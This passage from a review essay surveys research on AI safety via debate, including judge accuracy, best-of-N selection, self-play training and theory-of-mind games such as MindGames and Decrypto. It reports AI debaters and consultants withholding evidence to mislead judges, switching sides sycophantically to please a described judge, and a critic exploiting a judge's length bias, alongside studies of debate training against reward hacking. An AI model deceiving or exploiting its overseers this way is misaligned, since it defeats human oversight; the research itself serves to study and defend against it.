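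Michael and colleagues' judges often had difficulty getting new quotations from GPT-4, even when they asked plainly. In its debates, 35% of the material it quoted had appeared before, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 may have failed to consider what the judge needed, or it may have been bad at searching a long story.

### Experiments since 2025

Some researchers still hide stories from judges, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this design has the advantage of leaving the judge's ability to reason intact. But much recent work gives the judge all the evidence and makes the debaters more capable instead, since people who oversee advanced AI may have all the documents and still not understand them.

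Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that a judge who lacks information is a poor stand-in for one who lacks ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for an error too subtle to follow. On expert-level questions where two strong models disagreed, a weaker model judged correctly 49.2% of the time after a standard debate. It judged correctly 62.1% of the time when the strong models instead looked for the source of their disagreement together and could change their minds. This collaborative method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, so it offers no special protection against one that is lying.

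Debate can help even when the judge sees all the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of stronger debaters with weaker judges. A strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a critic argued that the solution was right or wrong. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no difference in two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Rebuttals added nothing. Elasky and colleagues also suspect that some of the earlier gains in debates where the judge could not see the story came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

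People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The five experiments with human judges involved 507 people. Judges first said which of two claims they believed, then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the two groups started ten points apart, so part of the gain from debate may have come from the debate group happening to start with unusually low accuracy.

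Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The researchers recorded all the judges' initial beliefs but did not show them to the debaters, so the debaters argued without knowing whether the judge already agreed with them.

Human judges can be biased. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about stories, and 245 of them explained their verdicts. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, but no basis for a decision protected judges from the biases under study.

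Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models, not only to question them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, and the first replies before a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this line of work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from an automatic grader without doing the task properly.

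Debate helps the judge fairly reliably when capable debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see. When the judge sees everything, the benefit depends on who is judging and on whether the debaters know more than the judge.

### A correct verdict is not a measure of theory of mind

Judge accuracy measures whether debate leads judges to the right answer, not whether either debater considered what the judge knew. An honest debater can win by being right, because many of the relevant passages in the story will support the true answer. A debater who quoted every sentence about whistling would include Tam's childhood signal and persuade the judge without noticing that the judge needed it. Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when the debaters could present only quotations. Choosing quotations may involve some thought about the judge, but a good search for relevant sentences could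 produce the same selection.

Better modelling of the judge can lower the judge's accuracy. A consultant arguing for a false answer does best to withhold the passages that would expose it, which works only because the judge hasn't read them. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of such a consultant. If the consultant became better at exploiting the judge's ignorance, the judge would be wrong more often. In a debate, both sides might improve at once, leaving accuracy unchanged.

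The verdict also depends on the judge's ability. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles in which the judge had all the information. Eleven resulted from the judge's errors of logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. A clearer explanation might have changed some of these verdicts, or the judge might not have understood any explanation.

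Studying the debaters' mistakes doesn't settle the matter either. Khan and colleagues found that poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Often the debater had overlooked a decisive passage or repeated an old one, possibly because of a failure to search the story properly. A debater who quotes Oru's radio signal but leaves out the childhood scene makes a different mistake, which is to find the evidence but misjudge how the judge will interpret it. Both mistakes count as poor use of evidence, and either can lead to a wrong verdict.

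## Whether debaters adapt to the judge

Suppose a debater quotes both Captain Oru's radio signal and the childhood scene that explains it, and wins. The debater may have worked out that a judge who hadn't read the story would need both passages. Or it may have learned from earlier debates that this judge rewards speeches with many quotations. Or the judge may prefer the longer speech, in which case any fluent speaker could have won the same way.

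More than one of these explanations can be true of the same debater, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the judge changes. If a new judge has already read the opening pages, a debater that models the judge's knowledge should leave out the childhood scene and use the words for something else. A debater that has only learned what the old judge rewarded would keep quoting the scene. A longer speech would keep its advantage with any judge who likes long speeches, whatever that judge has read.

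### Selecting the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. They used a method called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts that compete for each speech:

1. The debater writes many drafts of the same speech, with enough randomness that they differ. The program looks for drafts of 70 to 150 words.
2. Software removes the debater's private notes and checks the quotations against the story.
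3. The program adds each draft to the transcript, next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is better.
4. Another language model, the preference model, reads the result without having seen the story. The draft's score depends on the probability this model gives to the debater's answer.
5. The draft with the highest score goes into the debate, and the program discards the others.

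In one example, two drafts argued that a story's narrator does not see a con man as a hero. The preference model gave this answer a probability of 99.98% after one draft and 95.4% after the other, so the first draft ranked higher.

The debater never sees or learns from these scores. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the model judge, so the method tries out each speech on a copy of the judge, much as the search program did in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. If the winning draft explains something the judge didn't know, the debater may have included the explanation by chance.

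Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when the best of several drafts was selected. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are fitted to wins and losses. Claude 2.1 rated 79 points higher with the best of four drafts than with a single draft, equivalent to beating the single-draft version in about 61% of debates. GPT-4-Turbo kept improving up to 16 drafts and then levelled off.

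Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection could improve the consultants defending wrong answers more.

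Some of the benefit depended on using the same model to pick the drafts and to judge. When GPT-4-Base, an earlier stage of the model without chat training, picked the drafts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate than when GPT-4-Turbo picked them. People also differed from model judges in what persuaded them. Model judges rated one version of Claude 2.1 above a version of GPT-3.5 by 139 points, but the two produced very similar results with human judges. But drafts that GPT-4-Turbo had picked also worked well on people, so selection must have favored some qualities that were effective with both kinds of judge.

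### Training debaters against copies of themselves

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate, and reported the results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against copies of itself on stories hidden from the judge.

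In each practice debate, the program chose one side to learn from. At each of that side's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches and the debate split into two versions, so two turns produced four endings. The judge, a GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned on human verdicts, gave a probability to each answer at each ending. A speech's reward, r, was the average probability that the judge gave to the speaker's answer in the endings that followed that speech.

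Suppose one opening speech led to endings at 0.6 and 0.8, and the alternative led to endings at 0.4 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. The training method converts the difference into a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

$$P(\text{first}\succ\text{second})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_1-r_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4}}\approx 0.80$$

The researchers chose the value 7 for debate. Training then makes speeches like the first more probable and speeches like the second less probable, without changing the model too much. Larger differences in reward have more influence. Each practice debate gave three comparisons, one between the opening speeches and one between the replies in each of the two branches. The researchers ran two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 comparisons.

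The model's win rate against other versions saved during training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward never depended on which answer was right. Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in a similar way, and the judge went from siding with them in 36% of cases to 50%. But the judge became no better at telling which consultants were right.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start, while the consultant quoted fewer, and 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Its rankings of successive versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with only 0.51 for the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the consultants may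 have learned quirks of one judge, while the debaters learned ways of arguing that are more generally useful.

This is good evidence that the debaters hadn't merely learned to please one judge. It is weaker evidence that they had learned to consider what a judge knows. Neither GPT-4-Turbo nor GPT-4o had read the story, so quoting more of it was a good strategy with both. A debater that had learned only to quote more would score as well as one that understood why the quotations helped.

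The researchers also found little sign that debaters won by answering each other. They showed the judge speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a real debate and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant apparently came from showing the judge the evidence on both sides.

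### Choosing the side that the judge favors

A more direct sign of adaptation would be a debater that changes its behavior when it learns something about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this in o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used moral dilemmas and questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

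To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it each question five times and took its most frequent answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, leaving 145 of the original 300. Consistent answers don't show that a model holds a belief as a person does, and Carro and colleagues call the method relatively weak.

They then wrote a description of a judge likely to disagree with the model. If a model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, its judge might be a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The model received the question, the description and the goal of convincing the judge, and chose which answer to defend.

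All four models often chose the answer that suited the judge instead of the one they had given before. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they expected to argue alone as consultants, and the two OpenAI models when they expected an opponent.

This shows theory of mind in a modest sense. The model was told the judge's character and had to infer which answer such a person would prefer, then use that inference to win. A debater that ignored the judge would have had no reason to switch.

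But the prompt gave the models much of what they needed to adapt. It included the aim of convincing the judge and described the judge in the same question that asked for a choice. A model might get from "vindictive" to "in favor of revenge" just by associating the words. Chat models also tend to agree with opinions in a prompt even when they haven't been asked to persuade anyone. Carro and colleagues themselves call the switching sycophantic. Their comparison can't separate this habit from a strategy, because removing the description removes both the information about the judge and the opinion to agree with.

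One way to separate them is to keep the description but say it describes a spectator who has no vote, not the judge. A model that is trying to win should ignore the spectator's views, while a model that agrees with any opinion in the prompt would still switch to match them. Another way is to leave out the description and have the judge make a few remarks on a different subject, so that the debater has to infer the judge's values from those remarks.

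The actual judge also differed from the one described. It was Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective, and only the debaters saw the description. The experiment therefore shows which side models take before an imagined judge, but can't show whether their speeches would have persuaded that judge. Moreover, the description was about the judge's values, and a debater might adapt well to those but still fail to notice that the judge had never heard of Oru's brother.

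### What the judge brings to the debate

A debater may also win because of something about the judge that it never considered, such as the judge already agreeing with it. In the same experiments by Carro and colleagues, all four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as support for the principle that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues noticed something similar in 2024: debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded.

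However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same verdict on a question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its own beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. Models with similar training are likely to share many moral views, so a debater defending its own belief was probably often defending the judge's belief too. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments and rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the better arguments lost, agreement with the judge may have mattered more than the quality of the arguments.

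In 2026 experiments on science and technology questions with right answers, Carro and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be. They told some model judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then showed both groups the same debates.

| Judge and instructed belief | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
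| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the same speeches left each group slightly more attached to its existing belief. The debaters didn't know which kind of judge they had, so they couldn't have adapted. A judge following an instruction to believe something may also be harder to persuade than one that is merely mistaken, since changing its mind would mean disobeying the prompt.

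Experimenters can check for prior knowledge by having the judge answer before reading any arguments. Khan and colleagues' model judge did no better than chance this way, so it evidently had no useful prior knowledge. They had first tried debate on ten standard tests, with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters. On nine of them, GPT-4 did better without a debate.

The order of speeches also matters. When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiments on moral questions, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker sees the other's latest argument before replying and has the last word. Its advantage may therefore come from adapting to the opponent, or from the judge giving more weight to the last argument it read, and neither requires the debater to think about what the judge knows.

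If both debaters write at the same time, neither has this advantage. But the judge still reads one speech before the other, and model judges can favor an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the two answers, even when it had been more than 98% confident. They had model judges read every debate twice, once in each order, so that neither answer would benefit overall.

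In a small tournament, Khan and colleagues let debaters write speeches of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo favored the longer ones. Before they controlled for length, they couldn't tell whether a new method had produced better arguments or just more words. They therefore made best-of-N accept only drafts within a narrow range of lengths.

Judges' preference for length still matters with newer models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in 2026 to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions before a weaker judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and it soon won almost every time. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when it saw solutions without criticism. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%,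 compared with 72.6% without a critic. The researchers think debate training probably teaches the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

The critic had learned to produce what this judge rewarded, and the judge rewarded it because of a bias that other judges share. Based on win rate alone, the critic would have seemed to have become much more persuasive.

### Asking the debater to predict the judge

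A more direct test would have the debater predict the judge's reaction, then change what the judge knows. It could work as follows:

1. The judge privately gives a probability for each answer before reading any speeches. The debater predicts this number.
2. The debater writes a speech and predicts the probability that the judge will give to its answer afterwards.
3. The judge reads the speech and gives a new probability, which the debater doesn't see.
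4. The experimenter repeats the debate with a judge who has read one more passage, tells the debater which passage it was, and compares both the predictions and the speeches.

The usual score for a prediction is its squared error, $(\hat p-p)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the prediction and $p$ is the probability the judge actually gives. Lower scores are better. If the debater predicts 0.80 and the judge gives 0.55, the score is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

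Suppose the honest debater in the Oru story quotes only the radio signal. A judge who knows nothing else ends at 0.55, but one who has read the childhood scene recognizes the whistle and ends at 0.80. Here are three debaters' predictions:

| Prediction for the judge who hasn't read the scene | Prediction for the judge who has | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.031 |
| 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.016 |
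| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0 |

The debater in the first row assumes that everyone will understand the whistle. The one in the second row gets a lower error by predicting a number halfway between the two results, but it doesn't distinguish between the judges. The predictions therefore need to have a low error and also differ between the two judges by about as much as the results do, which here is 0.25.

Good predictions would show literal theory of mind. The debater would also have to change its speech to show functional theory of mind, explaining the whistle to the first judge and giving the second new evidence instead. A debater might correctly predict that its speech will fail and still deliver it.

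The experimenter would have to look at the debater's own drafts, without best-of-N selection. Otherwise, if the preference model received the same extra passage as the judge, it might choose different drafts, and the speeches would seem to adapt even if the debater wrote the same mixture of drafts as before. Speeches of equal length, written simultaneously, would remove two of the other advantages.

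Nobody appears to have published this complete test for Debate, but some studies include parts of it. Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities after every round, but the debaters could see them. In 2026, Carro and colleagues varied what judges believed but didn't tell the debaters. Outside Debate, *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasion task in which a model infers the other person's intention, desire and belief from the conversation, and then chooses a strategy. Researchers can therefore see the model's inferences, but to find out whether the strategy depends on them, they would still have to change the listener's beliefs and check whether the strategy changes too.

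The closest experiment so far asked debaters to predict only whether they would win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of their three speeches, the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. These estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the last, but they should average 50% because only one side can win. By the end, both sides put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of the debates.

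When two debaters each put their chance of winning at 83% and one loses, their average squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.25 if both had said 50%. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1% over the debate.

These models are now outdated, and Prasad and Nguyen were studying confidence, so they didn't vary what a judge knew. Overconfidence also doesn't rule out some understanding of the judge. A debater might overestimate its chances by 30 points every time and still correctly predict which of two speeches would better persuade a particular judge. Comparing its predictions for two judges with different knowledge would cancel out this constant error.

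## Experiments that change only what the listener knows

Researchers can also compare two listeners to test what a model does instead of what it predicts. They keep the task, rules and evidence the same but change what one party knows, which changes the right action. For example, a debater that always explains Captain Oru's whistle is right to do so only if the judge hasn't read the childhood scene.

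Let $e_0$ be how often a speaker explains a fact to listeners who don't know it, and $e_1$ how often it explains the fact to listeners who do. If the two kinds of listener are equally common, the speaker's share of right choices is

$$\frac{e_0+(1-e_1)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{e_0-e_1}{2}$$

A speaker that ignores the listener has equal $e_0$ and $e_1$, so it scores 50% whether it always explains, never explains or decides by coin toss. Speaking more fluently does not raise its score.

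Since 2025, researchers have built at least four games around this idea, all simpler than Debate or Mafia. The games differ in whose knowledge varies and in whether the model is told about the difference in the prompt or has to infer it.

### Persuading a target with unknown wishes

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a persuasion task called MindGames, which is unrelated to the Mindgames Arena competition. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five.

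The researchers arranged every game so that the target at first prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns everything, it chooses a third proposal. The persuader can't lie, so success depends on what it leaves out.

The target is a program with a positive, negative or neutral preference for each effect. It picks the proposal that best fits those preferences, given the facts it has. It truthfully answers questions about its information and preferences, but it offers nothing unprompted and does not account for what the persuader may be withholding.

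In one round, the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. It initially favors proposal C, but the persuader wants it to choose A. The persuader says that A will slow development and that C will speed it up, and the target switches to A. If the persuader had added that B slows development and raises public trust, the target would have chosen B.

In the Revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, while in the Hidden condition it has to ask. The two conditions therefore differ in what the persuader knows about the target, not in what the target knows. But what the target wants and which facts it lacks also vary from game to game, so no single message works every time.

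A persuader who reveals facts at random will sometimes succeed by luck. Suppose it makes n random picks from the nine facts, possibly repeating itself. It needs to name both of the useful facts and neither of the two that would spoil the result, which happens with probability

$$\frac{7^{n}-2\cdot 6^{n}+5^{n}}{9^{n}}$$

This is highest at six picks, where it reaches 7.5%.

The 124 human persuaders succeeded in 29% of Hidden games and 22% of Revealed games. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, succeeded in 78% of Revealed games, but its success rate in Hidden games was 11 percentage points lower than people's. It typically disclosed two or three facts in its first message, before it could know which ones would help. People disclosed 0.5 facts on average and asked more questions. Their success rate rose from zero after the first message to 29% after the eighth, while the models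 did no better with eight messages than with one.

Moore and colleagues also changed the Hidden game, with 20 games per version. Telling o1-preview that it might want to ask questions didn't help. Showing it a successful game raised its success rate to 60%, and making it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing raised it to 80%. So o1-preview could use the answers but rarely sought them. The researchers regard asking as part of theory of mind, since a persuader who thinks of the target as having its own wishes will want to know them. A chat model's habit of giving information straight away could also produce this failure.

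In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and then replaced the program with human targets. Some were assigned wishes to act out, and others followed their own.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
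| Person with assigned wishes | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned wishes | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own wishes | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own wishes | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance in the Hidden condition. With role-playing targets, it asked even fewer questions, 0.4 per game, but still persuaded half of them. The researchers calculated that the program, given the facts disclosed in those conversations, would have switched in only 2% of them. People volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals looked equally good to them, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice.

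The results with human targets are rough. The researchers excluded 182 of the 413 role-play games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned wishes, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. But the difference between human targets and the program is large. This matters directly for Debate because the judge may also be a cooperative person, and a persuader can succeed with such a listener after learning very little about them.

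Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand wishes and beliefs as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them. They acknowledge that o3's failure could also come from weak planning over several steps, limited memory or an unusually uncooperative target. The human scores are also hard to interpret. People did no better when the game showed them the target's wishes and beliefs, which suggests that many had trouble with the rules or the arithmetic. Some never succeeded and others succeeded every time. The human average of 29% is therefore a low standard, but o3 still scored far below it.

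### Hints for a partner and an eavesdropper

In the word game Decrypto, Alice gives hints that should help Bob but not Eve. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve never sees. On each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit. Bob and Eve separately guess the code, and then everyone sees it. Eve wins if she guesses two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns.

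In a sample game, the keywords were 1 *condition*, 2 *task*, 3 *issue* and 4 *device*. For the code 3-1-4, Alice offered "problem", "pristine" and "iPhone". Only Bob guessed it. The next code was 3-4-1, and the hints were "GitHub", "Xbox" and "shampoo". Bob knew the keywords, so he could connect GitHub, where programmers report faults, with *issue*. Eve had to connect it with the earlier hint "problem". She guessed 2-4-1, which matched "Xbox" with "iPhone" but missed the link between "GitHub" and "problem".

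Small models often gave hints that took no account of Eve. In one game, Llama 3.1 8B hinted at *house* with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion", "residence" and then "shelter". Each hint suited Bob, but anyone who had seen the earlier ones could tell what the last one referred to.

Human teams won four of ten games against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. The researchers then replayed the human hints with models as Bob. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% of the time, and no other model won more than 7%. Ten games give only a very rough human baseline, but most models were well below it.

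A simple program without a language model did better than any of the language models when it played both Alice and Bob. It chose and decoded hints using a shared table of how similar words are in meaning. The program won no games when it played Bob to a human Alice. Two players with identical associations can therefore cooperate very well without considering each other's minds, which is a reason for caution about any game in which a model plays with its own copy.

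*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* also describes two direct tests of theory of mind. The first adapts an experiment in which a child opens a sweet box, finds pencils inside and is asked what they expected to find, or what another child would expect. The model plays Eve and guesses the four keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then tell it the keywords and ask what it believed beforehand, or what a second eavesdropper who hadn't seen them would believe.

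Most models did well on the lenient version, where an answer passes if it differs from the true keywords. No model got more than 10% right on the strict version, which requires the answer to match the model's own earlier guess. The strict version is a doubtful measure of theory of mind, because the model has to reproduce four words it gave in a different conversation, and a second eavesdropper might reasonably have guessed four others.

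In the other test, Alice predicts what Eve will guess after hearing the hints. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it almost every time, even on the first turn, when she has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. Reminding the models that Eve doesn't know the keywords made no difference. The models had also chosen the hints themselves, so they were giving hints that they predicted would let Eve find the code.

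Llama, from 2024, avoided this mistake and scored slightly higher than the other models on the lenient version of the first test. However, it predicted Eve's individual guesses less accurately than they did. A model that always predicts success will be right about 52% of the time without considering what Eve knows, so accuracy alone would have hidden the failure. The abstract of the 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the claim that reasoning models are significantly worse at these tasks than older ones.

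### Agreeing on a word without speaking

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, removed conversation. In their Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too, such as the main station as a meeting place in a strange city.

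In one round, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*.

| Condition | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The partner is a surgeon | The partner is a tailor | *stitches* |
| Asymmetric | The partner is a surgeon | Nothing about the partner's job | *scalpel* |
| Zero knowledge | Nothing about the partner's job | Nothing about the partner's job | *bicycle* |

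The prompt also tells each player what the other knows. Between the first two conditions, the tailor's information about the surgeon's job stays the same and only the surgeon's knowledge changes. A tailor who takes this into account should switch from *stitches*, which suits both jobs, to *scalpel*, because the surgeon no longer has a reason to think of tailoring. The surgeon's choice is less informative, since a surgeon who thought only about surgery would also pick *scalpel*.

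The team tested 14 models in 90 games each, covering ten pairs of professions, three conditions and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word in nearly all the symmetric and asymmetric games. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of the asymmetric games, usually because the player in the tailor's position didn't account for what the partner didn't know. In the zero-knowledge condition, almost all models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded only 10–30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had trouble in this condition without that instruction.

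Rocca and colleagues examined the written reasoning in failed games and often found a player assuming that the other player shared its private knowledge. In many other failures, the model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly, showing literal but not functional theory of mind.

The expected answers are easier to defend in the first two conditions than in the third. A surgeon who sees *fabric* and *stitches* next to *scalpel* might guess that the partner works with cloth and sensibly choose *stitches*. It isn't clear that people would pick *bicycle*, because the researchers didn't test any human players. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the players, also generated the word lists and classified the reasoning. It may have found its own associations especially natural when it played.

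### Asking, telling or passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) turns the Sally-Anne story into a game that the model and its teammate B play against C and D. The players watch objects go into containers, and anyone who leaves the room misses what happens there. The model can then ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in it, either of which loses half a point, or pass without losing anything. At the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

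In a sample round, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. The table gives the team's scores for this round and for one in which B stays to watch.

| What B saw | If the model passes | If the model tells B about the ball |
|---|---|---|
| B left before the change | 0 | 0.5 |
| B saw the change | 1 | 0.5 |

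Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on four tasks. The model had to recognize whether its own information might be out of date, whether B knew about a change, whether B's belief was true, and whether the player it could help was a teammate or an opponent. Ten people, recruited from online groups on AI alignment, did well on all four tasks. Always giving the same one of the two plausible answers would score 50%.

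Most of the analysis covers models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Ackerman reports that models released before GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance on any task, while the most recent ones reached human level at modelling others. None did much better than chance at recognizing their own ignorance. When models could reason first, even older ones did well at modelling others, and the best were nearly perfect on every task.

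The detailed results are more mixed. Without reasoning, GPT-4o, from 2024, chose correctly 90% of the time when it had to tell whether B knew about a change. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 98% on that task but only 60% when it had to tell whether B's belief was true. By the formula above, 60% means that it told the answer to a mistaken teammate only about 20 percentage points more often than to one who was already right. Without reasoning, models tended to tell B the answer whether or not B needed it.

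Two further experiments help identify the source of the difficulty. In the first, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the rules the same. The table shows the average for seven of the more capable models, without reasoning.

| Task | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% |
| Teammate's true or false belief | 64% | 97% |
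| Teammate or opponent | 61% | 77% |

The models could usually choose the right action once they had the list, so they understood the rules. In the second experiment, six models answered questions about the original stories instead of acting, and they correctly identified the content of B's false belief 99.7% of the time. They had the literal ability to identify what B believed but often didn't use it when they had to act.

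Ackerman also made the stories longer in two ways. Adding events that didn't affect anyone's knowledge made little difference to the models without reasoning, but adding more changes in what the players knew or believed lowered the accuracy of models that had previously done well. This is some of the best evidence in the four studies that models keep track of what others know, because if length alone were the problem, both additions should have lowered accuracy.

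The result about a model's own ignorance needs more careful interpretation because the scoring can favor guessing. Suppose C puts an apple in a box, you leave while others stay, and you will have to name what is in the box. Asking B loses half a point but earns one, so you are certain to gain 0.5. Passing earns one point if the apple is still there. A player who thinks the apple probably hasn't moved should therefore pass, although Ackerman counts this as an error. But the models also did poorly when asked only whether they knew for certain what the box contained, with no points involved. They answered correctly 61.5% of the time.

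### Are newer models better or worse?

Decrypto and Ackerman's study seem to point in opposite directions.

| | Decrypto's theory-of-mind tests | Ackerman's game |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 | GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 series |
| What the model does | Says what Eve, or another player, believes | Asks, tells or passes |
| How it can tell who knows what | By setting aside the keywords it has seen | By noting who was in the room |
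| Written reasoning | Allowed | Allowed in some runs and not in others |
| Finding | An older model did better than reasoning models | Newer models did better, and reasoning helped |

Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "newer". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 came out before mid-2025, so Decrypto's newer models are among Ackerman's older ones. The claim that reasoning models had become worse also depends heavily on a single older model, Llama 3.1 70B, and doesn't cover GPT-5 or later models.

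The dates don't fully explain the different results, though. Ackerman found that even older models modelled others well when they reasoned in writing, but o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason before predicting Eve's guess and still expected her to know too much. The difference between the tasks, one asking for a prediction and the other for an action, doesn't explain the results either, because Ackerman's models were better at answering questions than at acting.

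The more likely explanation is that the two games require different reasoning. In Ackerman's game, a model can list who saw each event in the story, and the list nearly settles the answer. In Decrypto, Alice can see the keywords, which make her hints look obvious to her, so she has to imagine reading the hints without knowing the keywords. Rocca and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Models in their game often treated private knowledge as shared, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, needed a reminder when neither player knew the other's job.

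Models may therefore have become much better at tracking who has seen what, while still finding it hard to disregard what they themselves know. Researchers could test this by running the same recent models on both games, with and without written reasoning. A debater needs to disregard its own knowledge to notice that Oru's whistle has to be explained.

### How these listeners differ from a judge or a suspicious player

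Like a debate judge, the program in MindGames receives only the facts that someone else selects. But arguments don't affect it, and no opponent supplies what the persuader left out. In a debate, the other side would mention that proposal B raises public trust. A villager in Mafia might ask why the persuader had revealed only two facts.

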